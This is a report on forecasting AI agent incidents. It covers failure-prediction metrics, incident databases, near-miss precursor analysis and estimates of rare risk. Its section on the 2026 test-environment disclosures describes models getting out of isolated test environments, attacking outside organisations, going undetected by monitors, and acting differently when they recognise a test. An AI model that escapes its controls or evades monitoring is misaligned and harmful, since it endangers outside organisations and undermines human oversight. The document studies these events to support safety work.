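Other researchers try to predict during a session whether an agent will fail, and many report AUCs between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that such figures can be misleading. In its example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It solves one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate, without looking at the attempt, gets an AUC of 0.90 across the 20 attempts. Within either task its AUC is 0.5, because all ten attempts have the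 same score.

The same thing happened in large collections of agent runs. More than 99.93 per cent of the comparisons behind the overall AUC were between different tasks or different agents. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts by the same agent at the same task, early warning systems had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.55. Stopping runs early saved resources only once this AUC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

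*Last Step Matters* (2026) found similar results for signals of an agent's uncertainty. None of the signals had an average AUC above 0.60 halfway through long research tasks, and all stayed weak until the task was 80 to 90 per cent complete.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports better results, finding that simple features of an agent's first use of a tool, such as how many words the question and the search result share, predict later failure. But the researchers had deliberately corrupted some of the tool results, so the predictor may have succeeded partly by recognising bad results. Recognising them would be useful where tools are unreliable, but it is easier than predicting failure when the tools work.

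The distinction matters only for some decisions. An insurer comparing two companies' agents needs to know only which company assigns the riskier work, so a prediction based on differences between tasks is enough. A system that decides whether to interrupt a session has to detect trouble in that session. The AUC of 0.90 for machines may be ambiguous in the same way, since some machines could be riskier than others every week. Comparing different weeks for the same machine would show whether the model also predicts when an incident will happen.

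All three studies predict failed tasks, which are much more common than harmful incidents. An agent can fail without causing harm, or complete its task but delete somebody's files in the process.

### Lists without ordinary sessions

Public lists of agent incidents contain almost no cases in which nothing went wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing access to files, 158 of them with confirmed harm. Claude Code had 97 reports, Codex 61 and Cursor 37. Without usage figures, these counts don't show how the products rank by risk, and about 70 per cent of the reports came from public bug reports on GitHub.

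*The Agent Incident Registry* has a similar limitation. Of 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 involved actual harm. That 24 per cent is a share of published cases, so it can't serve as the probability that an agent's mistake causes harm.

A feature can look important or unimportant depending on where the cases come from. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 agent incidents, including demonstrations by researchers. Untrusted instructions, the cause behind *prompt injection* (hiding commands in text that an agent reads), account for 41 per cent of them. Of the 72 that happened in real use, only two were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker. The hazards included ordinary things such as a long inbox or an amount in the wrong unit.

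Anthropic advises that an agent's specific risk is "near zero" if it reads no untrusted content. That may be right for attacks, but the 62 cases suggest it is a poor rule for incidents in general. The catalogue can't show how poor the rule is, because it doesn't include agents that read only trusted content and caused no incidents.

### Which records to keep

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose that companies keep three kinds of record:

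- **Activity logs:** the instructions an agent received, the outside content it read, its written reasoning and its actions, with times and the version of the model.
- **System documentation:** how developers trained and configured the system, and what changed with each version.
- **Tool records:** which tools the agent could use, how it got access to them, what it tried to do and which errors occurred.

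Public incident databases contain almost no information about most of the candidate features, such as permissions and earlier faults. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports should include only the less sensitive parts of this information and that companies should keep the rest for investigators.

Short retention periods could be a problem. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic deleted inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. Guo and colleagues cite a survey that found data breaches take more than 200 days on average to detect. If some agent incidents take as long to detect, the logs from before the incident will be gone by the time anyone looks for them.

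The proposal is also meant for investigating incidents, whereas prediction needs ordinary sessions too. Ezell and colleagues would extend storage when an incident needs investigation or when an agent works in a risky setting. A forecaster would also want a random sample of all other sessions. It could be small, because the correction for sampling is simple:

true odds = model's odds × share of ordinary sessions kept

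A model trained on all of a company's harmful sessions but only one in 1,000 of its ordinary ones overstates the chance of harm. If it gives a session a 50 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 1, the true odds are 1 to 1,000, or about 0.1 per cent. For the same reason, Home Depot's score of 0.85 did not mean an 85 per cent chance of a breach.

Someone also has to decide which sessions went wrong. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes instructions for labelling whole sessions. Under these instructions, the labeller describes what the agent did rather than what it supposedly thought, and accepts that many sessions contain no failure. The failures include untested code and unfinished work, so a forecaster would need to add a separate label for harm.

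Outsiders rarely choose which records they see. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research groups to analyse the incident but limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. Records from one week around a known incident can help explain it, but they don't show how often the same warning signs appeared in weeks without an incident.

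A company with full logs can test a risk model on later sessions. It should compare the risk model with two simple rankings, one by amount of use and one by number of past incidents. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the AI model, the instructions or the tools, and report how many alarms staff had time to check and how many of those were correct.

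## Estimating accident rates from near misses

A company that logs ordinary sessions will also have logs of sessions that nearly ended in serious harm. Forecasters are interested in these near misses because they are more common than accidents. A hospital that has never given a patient a massive overdose may have stopped a dozen at the last moment, and those cases help forecasters estimate how often an overdose will reach a patient.

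Breach research has made little use of near misses. Wheatley and colleagues recommend using them, an idea they borrow from nuclear safety. Their example is the tsunami of March 2011, which hit two nuclear power stations in Fukushima. The Daiichi station lost all power, and three reactors melted down. The Daini station happened to keep one outside power line and avoided a blackout. Wheatley and colleagues ask whether Daini was "better" or "lucky". A list of meltdowns leaves it out, although it came close to having one.

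Breach records contain one kind of near miss, in which an organisation leaves data exposed but apparently nobody takes it. Wheatley and colleagues observe that almost-successful attacks seem to be reported less often. Loss databases that accept only events above a minimum cost also omit them.

### How precursor analysis works

Analysts call a near miss a precursor when they use it to estimate an accident rate. The best-known use of precursors is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. Its main aim is to estimate the combined risk from all American nuclear plants, rather than the risk from each one.

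The accident in question is severe damage to a reactor's core. The method has four steps:

1. Select the events that could have led to the accident. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 event reports from plants in 2024. NRC staff screened out 141 and analysed 24.
2. List the barriers that still stood between each event and the accident. Equipment that failed counts as failed. Equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing, since it might not have worked.
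3. Use those chances to estimate the probability that the event would have become an accident.
4. Add up the probabilities and divide by the observation time.

As a formula:

estimated accident rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ observation time

In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power supply and shut down automatically, and its backup generators started. The NRC estimated the chance of core damage at 4 in a million.

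Sometimes nothing happens, but a piece of safety equipment is out of order for months. The NRC then calculates how much the fault added to the probability of an accident:

added probability = (accident rate with the fault − usual accident rate) × duration

If a broken generator raises the accident rate from 1 to 3 in 100,000 per year and stays broken for six months, it adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability of an accident.

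The NRC normally calls an event a precursor if the probability that it leads to core damage is at least one in a million, but for some events the threshold is higher and depends on the plant. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in 2024 wasn't classed as a precursor, with a probability of 6 in a million, but the less dangerous event at South Texas was. The number of precursors is therefore a poor measure of risk, and a forecaster should use the sum of the probabilities instead.

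A few events usually dominate that sum. Hunter reports 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, both involving a loss of outside power, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. Because the shares are so unequal, the 74 events provide no more information about the accident rate than roughly five equally dangerous ones would.

### An invented case

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to prepare drug orders, and an analyst wants to forecast accidents in which a patient receives ten times the right dose. Dose-checking software misses 20 per cent of such errors, pharmacists miss 10 per cent, and nurses miss 5 per cent during the day and, by the analyst's estimate, 10 per cent at night. In two years the agent orders a tenfold dose five times, and each order is stopped before a patient receives it.

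| Near miss | Remaining barriers | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Day shift, everything working | Software, pharmacist, nurse | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001 |
| Night shift, software offline | Pharmacist, nurse | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Night shift, software offline again | Pharmacist, nurse | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Day shift, software offline, pharmacist approved the order | Nurse | 0.05 |
| Night shift, software offline, pharmacist approved the order | Nurse | 0.1 |

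(0.001 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.171 ÷ 2 = about 0.086 accidents a year

That is one accident in about twelve years, estimated from a record with no accidents.

The last event accounts for 58 per cent of the total, and its probability is the analyst's estimate of the share of errors that night nurses miss. The same estimate affects the two other night-shift events. If night nurses miss 30 per cent of errors, the total is 0.21 accidents a year, and if they miss 2 per cent, it is 0.04.

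Chance adds more uncertainty. If near misses arrive independently, the standard error of the rate is roughly

√(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) ÷ observation time = 0.113 ÷ 2 = 0.056

This is two thirds of the estimate itself, even if every probability in the table is exactly right.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

The method can count the same danger twice. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years, and its only backup generator is out of order 10 per cent of the time. An accident happens when the two coincide, so the true rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 accidents a year. In 100 years the plant will lose power about ten times. If the analyst gives each loss a 10 per cent chance of having become an accident, the losses add up to 1 expected accident. The generator will also be out of order for a total of ten years, during which one power loss is expected, so the generator faults add another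 expected accident. The total is 2 accidents in 100 years, twice the true rate. The NRC's yearly index adds events and faults together, so a forecaster shouldn't read it directly as an accident rate. Counting only the power losses, or only the generator faults, avoids the problem.

Choosing the observation period in response to an alarming event also makes the estimate too high. If the hospital group begins its study because of the fifth near miss, that event is certain to be in the data. Without that near miss, the estimate falls from 0.086 to 0.036.

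Unreported near misses make the estimate too low. If staff report only half of all near misses, the estimate is about half what it should be. The shortfall is greater if people are most reluctant to report the closest calls, because those were the most likely to become accidents.

The estimate is also too low when barriers fail together. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 is correct only if a pharmacist's mistake doesn't make the nurse's mistake more likely, but a nurse may trust an order because a pharmacist approved it. At Fukushima Daiichi, one tsunami disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The estimate also leaves out any route to disaster that nobody has thought of.

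People usually fix the cause of a near miss, so an estimate of the average danger during the observation period may be too high for the following year. A hospital that installs more reliable software after the fifth event should recalculate all five probabilities with the new software in place.

Because of these errors, a precursor estimate is often more useful for finding weak barriers than for predicting a rate. Hunter reports 16 precursors involving backup diesel generators in three years, which ties the highest number in the programme's history. That is a good reason to inspect generators, even though the ten-year trend isn't statistically significant.

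### Heinrich's triangle

Counting minor events and assuming a fixed ratio of serious events to minor ones would be much simpler than estimating a probability for every near miss. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. These numbers form *Heinrich's triangle* when drawn with the major injury at the top. If the ratio were fixed, 3,000 harmless accidents would imply ten major injuries.

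Heinrich's original records are no longer available to check, and later figures don't support a fixed ratio. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recorded injuries and illnesses in private industry fell by 36 per cent between 2006 and 2019, from 4.4 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers. The rate of fatal injuries at work fell by only 17 per cent, from 4.2 to 3.5 per 100,000. Some of the difference could come from employers recording fewer minor injuries. But a workplace with few minor injuries can still be dangerous. BP's Texas City refinery had a low injury rate before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005.

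The safety researcher Andrew Hale has defended the narrower claim that minor events can help predict major ones if both have the same causes. Suppose a factory has 1,000 cut fingers and 100 falls from ladders a year, and that one cut in 100,000 and one fall in 100 are fatal.

| | Cuts | Falls | Minor and serious events | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a campaign for safer knives | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 1.01 |
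| After it | 500 | 100 | 600 | 1.005 |

The number of events drops by 45 per cent, but expected deaths drop by only half a per cent. A forecaster who assumed a fixed ratio of deaths to events would have predicted 45 per cent fewer deaths. Counting only falls from ladders would have given the right answer, because the campaign did nothing about ladders.

This defence is reasonable, but even within one type of accident the ratio may vary between levels. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives figures for 63,005 events and conditions that the NRC programme evaluated from 1969 to 2005, all possible routes to core damage.

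| Probability of core damage above | Events | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 | |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 5.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 166 | 6.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 237 | 1.4 |
| 1 in a million | 262 | 1.1 |

The ratios at the bottom of the table may be low because some of the least dangerous events went undetected, and the numbers at the top are tiny. Either way, applying the ratio from the middle of the table to the rest would be wrong.

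Forecasters of AI incidents should at least avoid adding up minor events of different kinds. A doubling of minor deepfake scams does not help predict whether agents will disrupt a power grid. The number of files that agents delete and users recover may help predict permanent losses, if backups stay equally common.

### The test-environment disclosures of 2026

The Hugging Face hack and Anthropic's intrusions into three organisations, which the companies disclosed in July 2026, are detailed cases for trying precursor analysis on AI. Several OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

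OpenAI's news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, each at a different organisation, among 141,006 test runs. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. The first search had missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

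These incidents were accidents for the organisations affected, and someone forecasting unauthorised access should count them as such. They are precursors only to something worse, such as an agent leaving a test and disrupting a hospital or a power supply, so the forecaster has to choose which accident to forecast before listing the barriers.

| Barrier | What happened | Evidence on how often it fails |
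|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the test environment | Failed at both companies | Known failures, but no count of comparable test environments |
| Safeguards used on released models | Switched off or reduced for the tests | Anthropic's later trials on its own incidents |
| The model's own restraint | Of the three Anthropic models in the July report, one stopped when it recognised a real target | Reruns of the same situations |
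| The company's monitoring | OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, though staff had seen warning signs in late May; Anthropic noticed nothing until it searched | Later trials of new monitors |
| The outside organisation's defences | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI did; two organisations that Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing | Very little |
| What the agent is trying to do | Anthropic's models stayed with their assigned task; some of OpenAI's began working for the whole group of agents | Very little |

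The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. Monitoring would therefore have done little to stop a more harmful agent in those tests, unless the greater harm had made it easier to notice.

### Whether the barriers' failure rates can be estimated

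Reactor analysts can base failure rates on many years of experience with pumps and generators. AI researchers can get evidence another way, by restarting a model from the same point many times and counting how often it behaves differently.

Anthropic reran the incident in which the model stopped its attack. In most of the reruns, the model continued, so the good outcome may have been luck. An analyst who had seen only the original run might have greatly overestimated the model's restraint. In a simulated version of another incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

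Small changes to the situation had large effects. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. A single failure rate for the model would hide this difference.

It's also unclear how well the simulated results apply to real systems. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might be more careful with a real target, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

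Monitors are even harder to assess, because Anthropic tested them on only a few incidents, all of which it already knew about. It found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but another new set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the incident as having no real stakes. OpenAI improved its monitor using findings from its investigation before searching old records, so a high detection rate in that search would not show how well the monitor detects new kinds of incidents.

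The missed incident also shows how two barriers can fail together. Suppose a model's restraint fails 30 per cent of the time and a monitor misses a third of harmful runs. Both barriers fail in 10 per cent of runs if the failures are independent, but in 30 per cent if the reasoning that misleads the model always misleads the monitor too.

For the remaining barriers there is hardly any evidence. If an analyst can say only that each of three barriers fails between 1 and 30 per cent of the time, the chance of passing all three lies between

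0.01³ = 1 in a million

and

0.3³ = 2.7%

Even this range assumes independence. A precursor estimate for a major AI accident would therefore be mostly guesswork at present. The method is more promising for a smaller accident with fewer untested barriers, such as an agent in a test reaching an outside system.

Forecasters can also test their estimates on that smaller accident. Suppose they give agents that find an open connection a 30 per cent chance of attacking an outside system. They should then expect about six attacks in 20 such cases. If the estimate were right, 12 or more attacks would occur in about one in 200 sets of 20 cases. If forecasters see that many, the estimate is too low and shouldn't be used to forecast anything worse.

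### Test events and deployment events

Tests are riskier than ordinary use in some ways and less risky in others. In the tests, developers had reduced the safeguards and told models to break into something. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for an attack. It also found that the cyber safeguards of one released model would have blocked the three main incidents. But released models run in far more sessions and have access to customers' real systems.

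The two kinds of event therefore belong in separate series. The forecaster can still use test results to estimate one step in deployment:

expected accidents = sessions × share in which the agent attempts something harmful × share of attempts that pass every barrier

Tests can help estimate the last factor if the analyst adds the safeguards that released models have. They don't help much with the middle factor, because the testers asked for attacks.

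Even the test events don't all belong in one series. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so the incident belongs in a series on failures of model restraint but not in one on failures of isolation.

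A forecaster also has to allow for shared causes. All four incidents in Anthropic's search happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a supply-chain problem rather than four independent failures. Adding the OpenAI and UK incidents gives six incidents but perhaps only three independent causes. Public records can inflate the count further. The OECD's monitor lists the same three intrusions under two entries, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

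The estimated rate depends even more on the denominator. Anthropic's July search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The wider search found seven among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The first figure is closer to the rate in tests where a model might have had internet access, since the second counts many sessions that had nothing to do with hacking. The best basis for estimating a model's restraint would be the rate for tests with an open connection, which neither figure provides.

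Past rates may not continue. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks and OpenAI for two weeks after the incidents. Both companies have since tightened isolation and monitoring. The forecaster should lower the estimated rate somewhat to account for these changes, but newer models may also be better at getting around the controls.

### What happens to those who report

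In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misread an approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and all 92 people on board died. Partly in response, the US aviation regulator set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and others describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names before publishing anything. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involves an accident or a crime.

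Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Nuclear operators share detailed reports through a confidential database. Wheatley and colleagues suggest this as a model for cyber incidents, and they also think reporting will be broad and consistent only if the law requires it.

Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Most laws that require AI incident reports don't cover near misses, so the public depends on what companies choose to disclose. Automatic detection wouldn't find everything either. In one study they cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative-AI cloud services.

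A reporting scheme also needs a way to choose which near misses deserve attention. Gomez and colleagues tried a scheme on ten cases. It raised an alert about a vulnerable agent platform that had caused little harm but could have caused much more. It discarded the case of an alleged ricin plot, although they describe that case as a near miss too.

The European Commission could fine OpenAI and Anthropic up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales over the incidents they disclosed. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

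Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Act exempts research and that lawyers dispute whether it covers these tests. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

An investigation could make other companies less willing to search their records for similar incidents. That drawback doesn't justify exempting these cases, because outside organisations suffered intrusions and aviation's protection wouldn't cover an accident either. A confidential scheme could be limited to events that harmed nobody outside the company, such as an agent finding an open connection and not using it.

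Such a scheme would help developers learn about new failures, but it wouldn't necessarily give forecasters a rate. NASA warns that its reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to submit them. AI companies can do better because an agent's transcript exists whether or not anybody reports the session. A company can search all its transcripts, or a random sample, and publish the number of near misses and the number of sessions searched. If it repeats the same search every quarter, a rise in near misses is more likely to reflect the agents' behaviour than a change in reporting.

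## Estimating a risk that has few or no recorded events

Edwards and colleagues fitted their breach model to 2,253 events, and the model still seems to have underestimated how often the largest breaches would happen. Someone forecasting the most serious AI incidents may have three events or none.

Some kinds of serious harm do have recorded cases. By 2025, Wei and Heim had cited AI systems that helped people plan attacks with explosives and one that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The table shows the public record as of December 2026.

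| Serious harm | Recorded cases |
|---|---|
| Deaths in crashes of automated or partly automated cars | Yes |
| Self-harm after conversations with a chatbot | Yes, though few that describe one person's case |
| Fraud costing millions of dollars | Yes |
| Help with planning a violent attack | Yes |
| Agents breaking into outside organisations | Yes, disclosed in July and August 2026 |
| An epidemic that somebody started with AI's help | None known |
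| An AI system that people permanently lost control of | None known |
| A single AI incident with more than a million deaths | None known |

A forecaster can start from a count of recorded events for the first five rows, but needs other methods for the last three. "None known" also doesn't mean that no event has occurred. Investigators could, for example, trace an outbreak to a laboratory without learning that somebody there had used a chatbot.

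### The rule of three

Suppose an accident has the same chance p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no accidents at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p = 3 ÷ n

This is the *rule of three*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits its formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It also works for a yearly rate if events follow a Poisson distribution. After four years without an event, the upper limit is

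3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 events a year

At that rate, the chance of at least one event next year is 53 per cent, so four years without a serious incident don't rule out a better-than-even chance of one next year. Lowering the limit to one event per century would take 300 years without an event.

The limit differs from the best guess, which is zero events divided by four years, or zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) warns that an estimate of zero does not prove safety. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance per trial will be absent from 1,000 trials more than a third of the time.

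Kaur applies the same arithmetic to safety tests, in which researchers send a model harmful requests and count how often it complies. If the model complies with none of 299 requests, researchers can conclude, with a 5 per cent risk of being wrong, that it complies less than 1 per cent of the time. AdvBench, a common test with 520 requests, is large enough for that. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 requests with no compliance, and a model that received a billion such requests a year could still comply with 10,000 of them.

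A clean test is also weak evidence for one low rate over another. A model that complies with 0.1 per cent of requests is 0.77 times as likely to pass all 520 as one that complies with 0.05 per cent. At rates this low, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. Kaur concludes that existing tests are informative about common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### How the prior decides the answer

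A Bayesian estimate combines the record with a *prior*, the analyst's belief about the rate before seeing the record. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this approach for AI because it lets analysts combine expert judgement with limited data. A convenient prior for a yearly rate is a gamma distribution, which works like an imaginary record of a events in b years. After k real events in t real years,

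estimated rate = (a + k) ÷ (b + t)

Suppose one analyst's prior is equivalent to one event in 5 years and another's to one event in 200 years.

| | One event in 5 years | One event in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated yearly rate before seeing the record | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| After four quiet years | 1 ÷ 9 = 0.11 | 1 ÷ 204 = 0.0049 |
| Chance of at least one event in the next ten years | 53% | 5% |
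| Estimated yearly rate if an event happens in the fifth year | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20 | 2 ÷ 205 = 0.0098 |

The years without an event nearly halve the first estimate and barely change the second. After an event, the two analysts' estimates still differ by a factor of 20. It would take 190 years without an event to bring them within a factor of two of each other.

A forecaster should repeat the calculation with a second prior that other informed people would accept. If the answer changes tenfold, it depends mostly on the prior. Choosing a prior just after a well-known failure is risky, because experts may give that failure too much weight. If the failure influenced the prior and is also in the record, the calculation counts it twice.

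### Whether past years resemble the next one

Both calculations assume that the trials are *exchangeable*, meaning that the order of the outcomes carries no information. The years in the record are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change the forecast for next year.

This is hard to believe for AI because developers release new models every few months, so a four-year record mostly describes models that few people still use. Permissions change too. An agent's record from when it could only draft payments provides no evidence about how often it would send money to the wrong account. Agents also increasingly work in teams, and Vaid found that they can learn to cheat from one another.

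The effect on the rule of three can be large. Suppose the rate doubles every year, so that it was r, 2r, 4r and 8r in the four quiet years. The expected number of events over the whole period is 15r, which the rule limits to 3. Then r is at most 0.2, and the limit for the fifth year is

16 × 0.2 = 3.2 events

If the rate instead halves every year because safeguards improve, the limit for the fifth year is 0.1. The same record of no events is compatible with up to 0.1, 0.75 or 3.2 events next year, depending on how the forecaster thinks the risk is changing.

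Safety tests need a similar assumption. Kaur points out that test requests have to resemble real ones, and that a model has to behave well for reasons that also apply outside the test. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, all its clean results have the same cause, so more tests of the same kind add little evidence.

Minor incidents of the same kind can provide a warning. If their rate per session changes whenever a new model comes out, the forecaster should use only the record since the latest release, which may cover just a few months. After three months with no events, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 12 events a year.

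### Counting sessions instead of years

One objection is that the risk should be measured per session instead of per year. Four years may contain 100 million agent sessions, and if none of them ended in a serious accident, the upper limit on the rate is 3 accidents per 100 million sessions. A company that plans 10,000 similar sessions would then have at most 0.0003 expected accidents, which is reassuring.

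It is less reassuring for a forecast that covers everybody. The limit for next year is then

3 × next year's sessions ÷ past sessions

If next year has as many sessions as the past four years combined, the limit is 3 accidents, and if it has ten times as many, the limit is 30. Both are higher than 0.75, which is the limit only if next year's use equals the past yearly average. Splitting the record into smaller units doesn't lower the worldwide limit, because the limit depends only on the ratio of future to past use.

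The objection holds when every session is a separate opportunity for the accident, the system and its permissions stay the same, and somebody would notice the harm. Robotaxis that drive the same streets with the same software come close to meeting these conditions. The objection fails for accidents that need something ordinary sessions don't contain, such as a user who wants to kill people or thousands of agents failing together. Sessions also share models, so 100 million sessions may amount to far fewer independent trials.

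### Borrowing cases from other dangers

If a harm has never happened, a forecaster can estimate parts of its risk from events that have happened. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for an attack in which one person or a very small group starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It estimates how many people could carry out such an attack, what share of them would try, and how often an attempt would lead to an epidemic.

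Righetti used cases of terrorist plots to judge how long attackers would persist, then compared the result with data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He used deaths in natural pandemics to help estimate how many people an attack might kill.

He put the current chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year, rising to 1.0 per cent if AI systems reached two specified levels of capability and nobody added safeguards. The 90 per cent ranges are wide and overlap, running from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without the new capabilities and from 0.15 to 13 per cent with them. Six subject experts and five *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1 and 0.6 per cent.

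The weakest input is probably the share of capable people who would attempt mass murder. Righetti rates the evidence for this input and two others as "Low". Experiments can improve one of the other two, the estimate of how much AI helps people with laboratory work, but nobody can run an experiment on how many people would attempt mass murder. Because the model multiplies its inputs, an estimate of this share that is ten times too high makes the final risk estimate ten times too high.

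Forecasters can't soon use the incident record to correct such an error, because four years without an attack are likely at either level of risk. The probability is 99.4 per cent if the risk is 0.15 per cent a year, and 96 per cent if it is 1.0 per cent. Righetti also notes that two researchers who used similar models of nuclear terrorism reached very different conclusions.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

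Engineers often calculate the chance of an accident from the failures that would have to cause it. A *fault tree* starts with the accident and works backwards. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and an OR gate joins failures of which one is enough. If the failures are independent,

AND: P(A) × P(B)

OR: P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The first large-scale use was a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

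A *Bayesian network* lets the chance of each failure depend on other events. Suppose hospitals use an AI agent to manage patient records, and records are permanently lost only if the agent deletes them and the backup fails. In one hospital out of ten, the agent has administrator access to both the records and the backup.

| | With access | Without access | Average hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the records in a given year | 20% | 1% | 2.9% |
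| Backup fails too | 50% | 1% | 5.9% |
| Permanent loss | 10% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

A fault tree that multiplied the two averages would give 2.9% × 5.9% = 0.17%. The network gives 1.0%, about six times as much, because administrator access makes both failures more likely. If an inspector finds that a hospital's agent has this access, the forecast for that hospital rises to 10%.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built Bayesian networks for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each network estimates

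yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step, each of which depends on the step before. Murray and colleagues first estimated the loss without AI, then adjusted the inputs based on how well AI systems did on two sets of hacking tasks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with AI at its October 2025 level than without AI.

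The weakest input is the link between test scores and real attacks, because there are no data on how many more companies a criminal can extort with a model that solves a particular puzzle. Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate this, and nine agreed to take part. Their estimates covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, the estimates came from a language model playing five invented experts.

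In the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The apparent reductions in risk in the two scenarios where AI seemed to help may also be partly an artefact, because the language model often gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so left out some very large losses. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The networks are more useful for finding which estimates experts disagree about.

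A model built from components also omits any failure that nobody thought of. Jackson and colleagues consider this a serious problem for general-purpose AI, which people use in too many settings for analysts to list every way it can fail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers fault trees and step-by-step probabilities but chooses methods that look for weaknesses in how people and organisations control a system. These methods can find hazards that a fault tree would miss, but they don't give a probability.

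### Asking experts

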